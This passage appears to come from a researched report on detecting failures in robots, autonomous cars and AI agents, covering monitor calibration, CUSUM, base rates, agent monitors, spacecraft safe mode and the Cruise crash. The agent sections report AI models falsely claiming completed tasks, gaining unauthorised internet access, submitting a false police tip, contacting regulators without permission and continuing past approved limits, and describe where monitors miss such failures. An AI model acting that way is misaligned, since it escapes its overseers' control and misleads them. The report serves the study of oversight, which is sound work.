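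Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured what happens when the assumption fails. In 14 experiments, they calibrated a robot monitor with the highest-score method. The monitor met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of the experiments on new runs of familiar tasks, depending on the target, but in at most 21% on unfamiliar tasks.

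The VLA-TuG monitor sets a threshold only if it can find one that meets a false-alarm target and a detection target together with 90% confidence. For most targets, it found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. That result is useful because engineers learn before deployment that the monitor is not good enough. Where it did find a threshold, both targets were always met on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm target was met in only 40–86% of cases.

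Engineers can also widen the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with reworded instructions, clutter and distracting objects to both training and calibration. For one model on a real robot, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real, rose from 0.41 with *SAFE*'s method to 0.54. However, flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because failures were common. For a second model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging everything. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the extra runs do not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in other ways.

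### Adding up weak evidence

A worn bearing may shift a reading by less than its normal noise, so no single observation justifies an alarm. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence over time. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the standard form. Let *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the probability density of a reading *x* in normal operation, and *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) its density after the failure. The monitor starts with a total of *W*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and updates it at each step *n*:

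*W*<sub>*n*</sub> = max(0, *W*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + ln[*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)])

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In normal operation, the logarithm is negative on average, so the total stays near zero. Without the floor at zero, a long normal period would push the total far below zero, and a later failure would first have to make up the difference.

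After the failure, the total rises by an average of *D* per step. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, or the information gained per step. If engineers want an average of *T* steps between false alarms, they can set the threshold at ln *T*, and the expected delay is then

delay ≈ ln *T* / *D*

For *T* = 10,000 and *D* = 0.05, this gives 9.21 / 0.05, or about 184 steps. If the noise follows a normal distribution and only the average changes, *D* is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so *D* = 0.05 corresponds to a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations. A shift twice as large gives four times the information:

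| Steps between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 0.32 | Delay for a shift of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 184 steps | 46 steps |
| 1 million | 276 steps | 69 steps |
| 36 million | 348 steps | 87 steps |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer makes the delay only 50% longer. At ten checks a second, the last row corresponds to one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The delay for the smaller shift is then 35 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels about 520 m. No other method can do much better on the same data, because ln *T* / *D* is also the theoretical lower limit on the worst-case average delay when false alarms are rare.

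The formula assumes independent readings and a known *f*<sub>1</sub>, but engineers do not know *f*<sub>1</sub> for a failure they did not anticipate. Suppose they tune CUSUM for an increase of 0.32 standard deviations, with the threshold at ln 10,000, and the actual increase is 0.2. The expected delay is about 700 steps, compared with 460 if they had tuned it for 0.2. The total no longer tends to rise if the increase is below 0.16 or the reading falls, and it stays at zero if the sensor freezes at its normal average.

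When the size of the change is unknown, a monitor can use a generalised likelihood ratio, which tries every plausible size and starting time and takes the best fit. This usually requires storing past readings and repeating the calculation at every step. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, reports that the delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rare. At ordinary false-alarm rates, the extra delay can be noticeable. In a simulation in *E-detectors* (2022), the longest average delay was 91 steps for a CUSUM designed for the actual change and 124 for the generalised version. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes another option, which is to tune the monitor for the least favourable case, roughly the plausible change hardest to distinguish from normal.

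All these methods need a defined set of possible changes to look for. A monitor that checks for any shift in a reading's average can still miss a change in how much the reading fluctuates.

### When failures are rare

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 fails, and the monitor detects 95% of failures but also flags 1% of successes. A million tasks would give these results:

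| | Tasks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 95 |
| Successes | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. In general, if *π* is the share of tasks that fail, *t* the share of failures detected and *f* the share of successes flagged, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Detecting every failure would hardly help, because only 100 of 10,099 alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. Conformal calibration at that rate needs more than 10,000 successful runs.

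A second monitor can help more if the system responds only when both raise an alarm. If the two are equally accurate and their errors are independent, about 47% of these joint alarms are real, but the pair detects only 90% of failures. The benefit is much smaller if the same conditions, such as glare from a low sun, cause false alarms in both.

Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to guarantee that at least 58–71% of VLA-TuG's alarms are real, but the figure depends on how common failures were in their tests. If one task in 10,000 failed, a monitor that caught every failure and met their strictest false-alarm target of 10% would still raise only one real alarm in a thousand. Such a monitor could reasonably make a robot slow down for a moment, but not abandon its task.

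### What no monitor can guarantee

A monitor that flags 5% of normal observations will never detect a failure that produces only observations from the other 95%. Such a failure is possible whatever score the monitor uses, unless it flags everything. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that no method can guarantee better than random chance without assumptions about which out-of-distribution cases matter.

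Their result concerns the worst case, but ordinary failures can come close to it. When the invented shop's refund agent misreads the return policy, it pays normal amounts to real customers, so a monitor that measures only amounts and recipients detects nothing abnormal. To catch the error, the monitor would also have to compare each refund with the policy.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study when a detector can learn from examples to recognise inputs unlike its training data. They use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which enough training data should bring a method close to the best achievable error with high probability. They identify a necessary condition for learnability and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They add that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

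*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every distribution under consideration. Non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the distribution, and several of the negative results then become positive. But a developer who doesn't know the distribution of future failures still can't tell how much data is enough.

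The choice of test can greatly affect how well a detector appears to work. In an early experiment, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) tested detectors on types of outlier not used to tune them. Their performance on realistic images quickly approached chance.

### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

*SAFE*'s detector is a small network that takes features from the last layer of the robot's model and produces a failure score. It is trained on successful and failed runs, each of which needs only one label, for its final outcome. The approach relies on the observation that when the robot was failing, these features fell in a similar region even across different tasks.

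The researchers kept some tasks out of training to test whether the detector would work on them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is chance. These are averages over four simulated combinations of robot model and task set:

| Score | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% |
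| Distance to nearest neighbours (cosine) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Prediction error (random network distillation) | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| *SAFE*, simpler network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 82.3% | 77.0% |

The distance and prediction-error scores also used examples of failure, comparing each observation with both successful and failed runs. Most scores were lower on unfamiliar tasks, but the spread of sampled actions hardly changed, perhaps because it does not depend on stored examples.

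A robot can fail at an unfamiliar task in a familiar way, such as by missing its grip on an object. Podolinsky and colleagues set a harder test by withholding a whole skill, such as pushing buttons or stacking objects. They counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the start of the failure, and they used an AI model to identify that moment from video. Their measure is the average share of failures detected in time as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. A monitor that flagged runs at random as they began would score 20%.

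| Monitor | Familiar skills | Withheld skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8% | 39.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three on familiar skills but worse than random flagging on a new one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for one robot model, measured by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, so random flagging scores 50%. The Mahalanobis distance scored 67% on familiar tasks and 51% on unfamiliar ones.

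VLA-TuG learns only from the part of a failed run before the failure begins, so it has to find warning signs instead of recognising a failure that has already happened, such as a dropped object. This gave it an advantage in simulation, but on a real robot with an unfamiliar task it scored only 25.8%, against 25.1% for *SAFE*.

### Good scores from late alarms

Researchers often calculate AUROC from the monitor's highest score in each run. Suppose a robot drops a glass at step 60 and the score jumps at step 70. If every failed run follows this pattern and the score never rises in a successful run, the AUROC is 100%, even though every alarm came too late to save the glass. A late alarm can still stop the robot from driving over the pieces, but AUROC calculated this way doesn't distinguish between alarms that could prevent a failure and alarms that could only limit the damage afterwards.

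A monitor can detect failures accurately but only after they have begun. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), every monitor reached an AUROC of 1.00 on one set of simulated tasks. On that set and another, only 29–38% of one monitor's alarms came before the failure began, and 7–21% of another's. *ReAP* (2026) also found that some of the more accurate monitors raised their alarms, on average, after the failure had begun. Monitors that gave earlier warnings tended to miss more failures or raise more false alarms. The average alarm time, a common measure that *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines, doesn't show whether alarms came early enough, because it isn't measured relative to the start of the failure.

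Li and colleagues show that a monitor can score well without using any sensors. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing robot continues until time runs out. In one real example, a robot that successfully pushed a chair finished at step 16, while one that failed continued to step 48. An alarm that always goes off at step 24 classifies both runs correctly.

They calibrated such a clock the same way as FIPER, a monitor that uses the robot's observations and planned actions. On the PushT task, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER. To confirm the cause, they ran 816 new simulated episodes and changed only the stopping rule. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50% when all runs had the same length and 96.5% when runs stopped at success.

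A fairer test compares only runs still in progress at a given step, so elapsed time gives no information about which will fail. At a quarter of the maximum time, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough runs to measure. Another remedy is to give less credit for later alarms. On a measure that did this, an alarm based only on elapsed time never did significantly better than FIPER.

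Li and colleagues also tested how much camera images improved a monitor that already used elapsed time and the robot's movements. In 1,248 simulated runs, adding the images raised AUROC by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 that the researchers had chosen in advance as a useful improvement. The result applies to one monitor on two tasks, and the robot's movements already reflect what its camera recorded.

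### Familiar objects in the wrong place

Stop signs and billboards are both familiar objects, so a monitor that scores anomalies by appearance may give a low score to a stop sign printed on a billboard, even if the car brakes for it on a motorway. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes such semantic anomalies as familiar objects in unusual contexts. Language models may be able to recognise them because they have learned about billboards and stop signs from much more than driving data.

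Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model that handles both images and text, on 235 computer-generated driving clips. They showed the model the scene before the car's decisive action and asked whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The model then compared its answer with the car's movement. This consistency check can accept an unusual scene if the car responds correctly.

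The two-step method detected 85 of 110 wrong actions and falsely flagged 15 of 125 correct ones. When the same model judged the video in a single step, it detected 59 and falsely flagged 9. If only one action in 10,000 were wrong, about one in 1,550 of the two-step method's alarms would be real, because it falsely flags 12% of correct actions.

The method was weakest on the more dangerous errors. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, it detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. The researchers chose the model by comparing candidates on 72 clips from the same collection, so these detection rates may be somewhat too high.

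That variant was also too slow to trigger braking. It took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip, and a car at 15 m/s travels about 700 m in that time. It could still help engineers find problems in recorded drives.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) returns to image features, this time from large general-purpose vision models. In simulated driving, the method detected anomalies about as well as GPT-4o, a large language model that also handles images, and it could locate them within the image. Because it evaluates only the scene, it could still raise an alarm when the car correctly ignores the billboard.

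## How soon are the failures of AI agents noticed?

A monitor on an AI agent works mostly with text, rather than the physical measurements, such as distance and speed, that a monitor on a robot or a car uses. The text records the agent's instructions and reasoning, the commands it sends to its tools and the tools' replies. Engineers call this record a log, trace or transcript. The time people take to notice a failure varies widely. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, but the AI company Anthropic took about seven months to find a case in which its model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test.

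### Why agents are hard to monitor

Every action in a failed run can be valid by itself. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 bank transfer, which is normal once, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. A permission check that evaluates each request separately approves all five.

Normal behaviour also varies so widely that two successful runs may have little in common. Many agent systems build a new workflow for each request and change it as the task develops, as Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent System Operations*. Conventional monitoring software can find unusual patterns in a log, but it misses an agent that follows a sensible-looking plan based on invented facts.

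The agent also writes much of the record itself. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, file storage and unrestricted command-line access. In several of the study's eleven cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its email program without reliably checking that the information was gone.

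The study's software, OpenClaw, prompted each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention. If the agent decided that nothing did, OpenClaw suppressed its reply. Scheduled tasks also often failed to run, so an owner who heard nothing could not tell whether the agent had nothing to report or had stopped checking. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), people seldom check on agents as they work, and errors can persist over many steps before anyone sees them.

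### Signals of trouble

The simplest monitors count steps, repeated commands, messages and money spent. They are good for detecting agents that get stuck in loops, flood one another with messages or keep delegating the same task to new sub-agents. Marín and Chaudhary report that one loop in *Agents of Chaos* lasted nine days. A limit on steps or spending would have ended it much sooner. But an agent that gives up halfway uses fewer steps than usual, so an upper limit does not catch it.

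Other monitors learn the order in which an agent usually calls its tools and flag departures from it. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this signal alongside resource use and output checks. These monitors raise false alarms when an agent finds an unusual but legitimate way to do its job.

A program can also compare the agent's claims with what actually happened. If the refund agent reports a refund of $100, the program can query the payment service to see whether it issued the refund. This check doesn't rely on the agent's report being true, but somebody has to write one for each kind of claim.

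A second AI model can read the whole record and judge it in context, without a separate rule for each failure. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) calls this contextual behaviour monitoring. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a model to check each step and, if it finds a failure, halt the run before the next step, but argues that such a model must be trained on examples of failure.

### Tests on injected and natural failures

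*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several signals on 2,823 runs. The agents used small open models and Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many runs, Dubey injected a failure at a known step, for example by corrupting a tool's reply. The main monitor learned only from successful runs. At each step, it predicted the text, tool use and timing of the next step, then added up the prediction errors with CUSUM.

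Detection depended heavily on the kind of failure. Across nine datasets, the monitor caught 48–100% of loops but only 0–20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. This is because looping changes how an agent behaves, while an agent with the wrong document keeps working normally with the wrong facts. None of the monitors of this type that Dubey tested detected goals that changed slowly.

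Dubey also collected 30 runs without injecting any faults, and 11 of them failed. In seven the agent stopped before finishing, in three it made up figures, and in one it gave an answer that its sources did not support. The monitor caught one of the three runs with made-up figures, and it ranked the failures no better than chance. Even after recalibration for these conditions, it flagged 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the final step was empty or contained only a tool command caught all seven unfinished runs with no false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to give a precise rate, but they resemble unanticipated failures more closely than injected ones do.

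The alarm threshold did not transfer between models either. A monitor calibrated on Qwen flagged 75% of Llama's healthy runs and could hardly tell good runs from bad. Recalibrated on Llama's own healthy runs, it reached an AUROC of 88.5%. A company that changes its model therefore has to collect new healthy runs before the monitor is useful again, and in the meantime the agent may also fail in unfamiliar ways.

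Programs that checked the agent's results did much better than the monitor. They recomputed the agent's stated total from its tools' replies and confirmed that it had made every call the task required. On one set of runs, these checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in that set, so he tested them unchanged on 120 later runs. They caught 93% of failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. By the 3/*n* rule, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.7%. The checks only work for tasks with known requirements, and they miss a wrong but plausible number if it came from a tool.

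### How much warning a monitor gives

Many failures leave little time for an alarm. Dubey applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs compiled by other researchers, and found that 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the start of the failure. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures. It caught 51% of those that continued for at least nine more steps, but these made up 7% of all failures. A much faster check tested whether each tool's reply had a form that the tool could produce. It flagged 218 failed runs, 215 of them within one step of the start of the failure.

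Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained their monitor on failed runs as well as successful ones, each labelled only with its outcome. After each step, the monitor estimates the probability that the current run will fail. They tested it on four public benchmarks with agents built on 39 models. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. On average, 15–39% of the run remained when the alarm came. Some simpler monitors caught at least 81% of failures on three of the benchmarks, but only shortly before the run ended.

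In one example, an agent trying to repair a phone's picture messaging kept repeating the same steps without changing the network mode. The alarm came at step 13, and the run failed at step 20.

The test runs came from the same benchmarks as the training runs, so these rates do not cover unfamiliar kinds of failure. The labels also missed some failures. Huang and colleagues checked five rules for customer-service agents and found violations in 21 of 265 runs labelled as successes. A monitor trained on those labels learns to treat such violations as normal.

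Monitors can also score well by using shortcuts. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that failed agent runs tend to be longer, the same pattern that Li and colleagues' clock relied on in robots. Monitors that try to identify the step at which failure became unavoidable can use another shortcut by always picking the last step. This matched the labelled step 67–96% of the time, but did little better than chance on failures where researchers could confirm the decisive step by replaying the run.

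### When a second model reads the record

A language model that judges the record may miss a failure because the agent claimed success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested monitors on runs in which an agent wrongly claimed success. Each monitor could send 10% of customer-service runs to a person for review. A small program trained on the words in the record flagged 72% of the false successes, but the best language-model judge flagged only 13%, little more than the 10% expected from picking runs at random. The judges tended to rate a task as more complete when the agent used confident language, whatever the real outcome. Half of the small program's alarms were false, and that share would rise if false successes were rarer than the roughly 7% in this test.

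Dubey's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better, catching 55% of failures and flagging 5% of healthy runs. It found every change of goal but only 18% of the corrupted tool replies. The behaviour monitor caught all the corrupted replies on the same data, so a system that uses both could cover more kinds of failure than either alone. Stronger models may make better judges, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used without special training, also did far worse than PrefixGuard in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

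### RiskGate

Marín and Chaudhary designed RiskGate, published in April 2026, for agents that stay within their permissions but become unsafe as their behaviour changes. It allows an action *x* only if

*S*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*x*) + *SB*(*x*) + *RG*(*x*) + *ε*

*S* is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, based on its past behaviour. *U* measures how far recent behaviour has drifted from a reference period, *SB* measures unequal treatment of different groups of people, and *RG* rises when a series of actions matches a suspicious pattern, such as the five transfers. The last term, *ε*, is a safety margin.

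RiskGate measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the refund agent's actions are normally 90% lookups and 10% refunds, but recently 70% and 30%. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15, whereas it would be zero if the shares hadn't changed. A rush of returns after Christmas could cause the same shift even if the agent is working correctly. If the agent misreads the return policy and refunds the wrong orders at its usual rate, the divergence stays at zero.

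Marín and Chaudhary compare their design, RiskGate, with the failures in *Agents of Chaos* and work through two attacks on paper, but they leave quantitative testing to future work. RiskGate therefore has no measured detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay. The comparison also uses failures that other researchers had already described, so it gives little evidence about new ones. Marín and Chaudhary only conjecture that their three risk terms cover the documented failures.

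### Matching the monitor to the risk

Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who receive its alarms. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* therefore proposes matching the effort to three factors. The non-profit's authors come from universities, companies and civil society. Their examples include the following:

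| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive data, affects health or safety, or can alter critical code | Schedules meetings or summarises text |
| Reversibility | Makes payments, deletes data or sends messages | Works in a sandbox or test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent is able to do) | Chooses and combines its own tools, or keeps a memory between sessions | Uses fixed tools and workflows |

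Where the need for checks is high, Partnership on AI recommends several layers of them: before an action, during it and across a series of steps. The refund agent has a fixed set of tools but makes payments, so the check before each payment matters most. An agent that can combine tools freely also needs a monitor that follows the whole series of steps.

These factors are harder to assess than they look in the table. Reversibility depends partly on the monitor, because Railway delays deletions by 48 hours and a deletion can be undone only if someone notices it in that time. The stakes depend on what the agent can access as well as on its assigned task, which may sound harmless.

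### Failures that went unnoticed for months

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its task was to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Filling in forms is a normal part of such work, so a monitor that looked only for unusual commands would have had little to detect.

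The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. This prevented harm but also meant that no detective would ask who had sent it. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic took more than two months to discover it, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms submitted on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of all the cases it found as minimal.

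The seven-month delay concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which gained access to outside systems in January 2026 during a security test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first missed the case because of a gap in its search. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, but left out some that belonged in this group. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

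Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software checked them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Reviewing only the flagged transcripts makes such a large search practical, but it misses any failure that leaves no sign of internet access.

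The January record also contained a much simpler warning. The model had tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and the model then tried to give up seven more times (Bouke, 2026, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*). An alert on failed abort commands could have led someone to notice the run the same day.

Bouke describes a similar delay at OpenAI. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and the case became public on 24 September.

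Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors the model during a run, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. This could have stopped the January incident at the start. The police tip was neither an escape attempt nor unexpected internet access, because the model's task was to use real websites.

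### What 22 incident records can show

Bouke examined 22 public records of agents that acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had approved. The records date from January 2025 to September 2026 and include both deliberate experiments and accidents. Only one comes from an agent in ordinary deployment.

In 13 records, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking a person for help. Five records don't include this information. The results in the other four were mixed. Google's Gemini stopped each of its three intrusions when it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model stopped its attack, but only after it had broken into an unrelated computer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop and could not. In an experiment, a Claude model contacted regulators and the media without permission.

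A second reader, who had not seen the first set of answers, agreed with 77% of them about whether the agent stopped. Bouke then tightened the rule so that a record counts among the 13 only if it states that the agent continued.

The 59% figure is not an estimate of how often agents continue, because runs in which the agent stops before doing anything wrong rarely lead to incident reports, and most are therefore missing. The records are also not independent, since four concern Claude models in tests built by the same outside company. A selected sample like this can show that a kind of failure occurs and which circumstances recur. In six of the records, for example, the agent could not have completed its task within the approved limits, which suggests that monitors should watch for repeated attempts at a blocked task. To estimate how often agents continue, researchers would need records of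 all runs, including uneventful ones.

The sample is not enough to calculate an average time to detection, because most of the records from evaluations do not include when anyone noticed the failure. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the known delays probably make detection look faster than it is.

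## What is a safe state, and when is stopping dangerous?

An alarm helps only if the system can then reach a condition that is safer than carrying on. For many machines, that condition is "off". A saw, for example, is much less dangerous once its blade stops turning. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a harmless condition. An aircraft at 10,000 m can't reach such a condition immediately, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing its essential functions after a failure, at least until it can land.

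Fail-operational designs need more equipment. Suppose each of a machine's computers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a trip. Comparing two computers can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong, so the machine has to stop on about one trip in 500. With three computers, the two that agree can outvote the third. The machine loses its majority only if at least two fail, which happens on about one trip in 330,000. A pair may be enough for a train, which can stop on the track, but not for an aircraft.

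Choosing a safe state is difficult for cars because they can stop within seconds but other traffic keeps moving. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop from 25 mph and 114 m from 65 mph. A stationary car that would only obstruct traffic on a city street can therefore cause a fatal crash on a motorway.

### Spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft engineers have worked out in detail what a safe state should contain. When a spacecraft's software detects a problem it cannot resolve, it puts the craft into safe mode. It cancels scheduled observations and turns off the scientific instruments and anything else the craft does not need to survive. It keeps the power supply, heaters, orientation control and radio running. A solar-powered craft usually turns its panels towards the Sun and listens for commands through an antenna that has a low data rate but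 does not need precise pointing.

The triggers for safe mode are mostly symptoms, such as low voltage, repeated computer restarts or the Sun appearing in the wrong place, so it can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated. Many spacecraft also have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a possible fault in the craft's own radio and tries the backup equipment without waiting for instructions from Earth.

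Normally only controllers on Earth can end a spacecraft's safe mode. They download its records, look for the cause and switch equipment back on in stages. The spacecraft can enter safe mode on little evidence because a false alarm usually wastes only some observing time, but controllers need much more evidence to end it because the original fault may still be there.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Compressing data while storing the commands for the flyby had overloaded its main computer. The onboard software switched to the backup computer and contacted Earth, without having to identify the overload, which nobody had foreseen. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the controllers had the probe operating again by 7 July.

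During the flyby itself, safe mode could have ruined the mission. The probe would pass Pluto only once, and the closest part of the encounter would be over before controllers could receive a message and reply. For that period, engineers programmed New Horizons to recover from a fault by itself and rejoin its schedule. An engine burn to enter orbit raises the same problem, since a spacecraft that shuts down its engine halfway may fly past the planet. The right response to a fault can therefore change during a mission, and engineers have to decide in advance when it does.

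### A ladder of degraded modes

A system that can only run normally or stop will stop too often. Safe degradation gives it intermediate modes, each with fewer functions. The following ladder is for an invented robotaxi:

| Mode | What the car does | Entry condition | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drives anywhere in its operating domain | All checks pass | – |
| Restricted | Drives at up to 25 mph and avoids motorways | The lidar's range falls below 80 m | The range stays above 100 m for five minutes |
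| Pull over | Finishes the journey at the nearest place clear of traffic | The remote centre has been out of contact for a minute, or restricted mode has lasted 20 minutes | The link works again and remote staff approve |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, turns on its hazard lights and unlocks the doors | The car has hit something, or cannot tell where nearby people are | A person has checked around and under the car |

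The car can move down the ladder by itself, and it can skip steps, as when a collision sends it straight to the last row. It needs better evidence to move back up than to move down. The gap between 80 m and 100 m keeps the car from switching back and forth in patchy fog, when the lidar's range may hover around a single threshold.

Each mode should need less working equipment than the one above it, as with the simple backup in a Simplex design. To pull over, a car must detect its surroundings, steer and find a suitable place, while stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. The lowest mode is therefore the most dependable, but it can be more dangerous than pulling over because it leaves the car in the path of other traffic.

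### What "minimal risk" means

Vehicle engineers call the state at the bottom of such a ladder the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the name is an overstatement. J3016 describes a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest level available, and it states that safety is outside its scope.

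A car that stops in the middle lane of a tunnel could therefore be in a minimal risk condition. The definition is also much less detailed than that of a spacecraft's safe mode, which lists the functions to keep running and includes a rule about who can end the mode. Defining the final state does not make it safe to get there. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped, then set off again to reach a better place to stop.

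### The Cruise crash

Koopman reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one on the technical causes. Shortly before 9:30 in the evening, the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

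| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly identifies a side impact |
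| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| 3.8 s | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. According to the technical report, no hardware or software had failed. The software registered the collision as a side impact, and the designers intended the car to pull over after one, although a map error also contributed to the decision. A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them.

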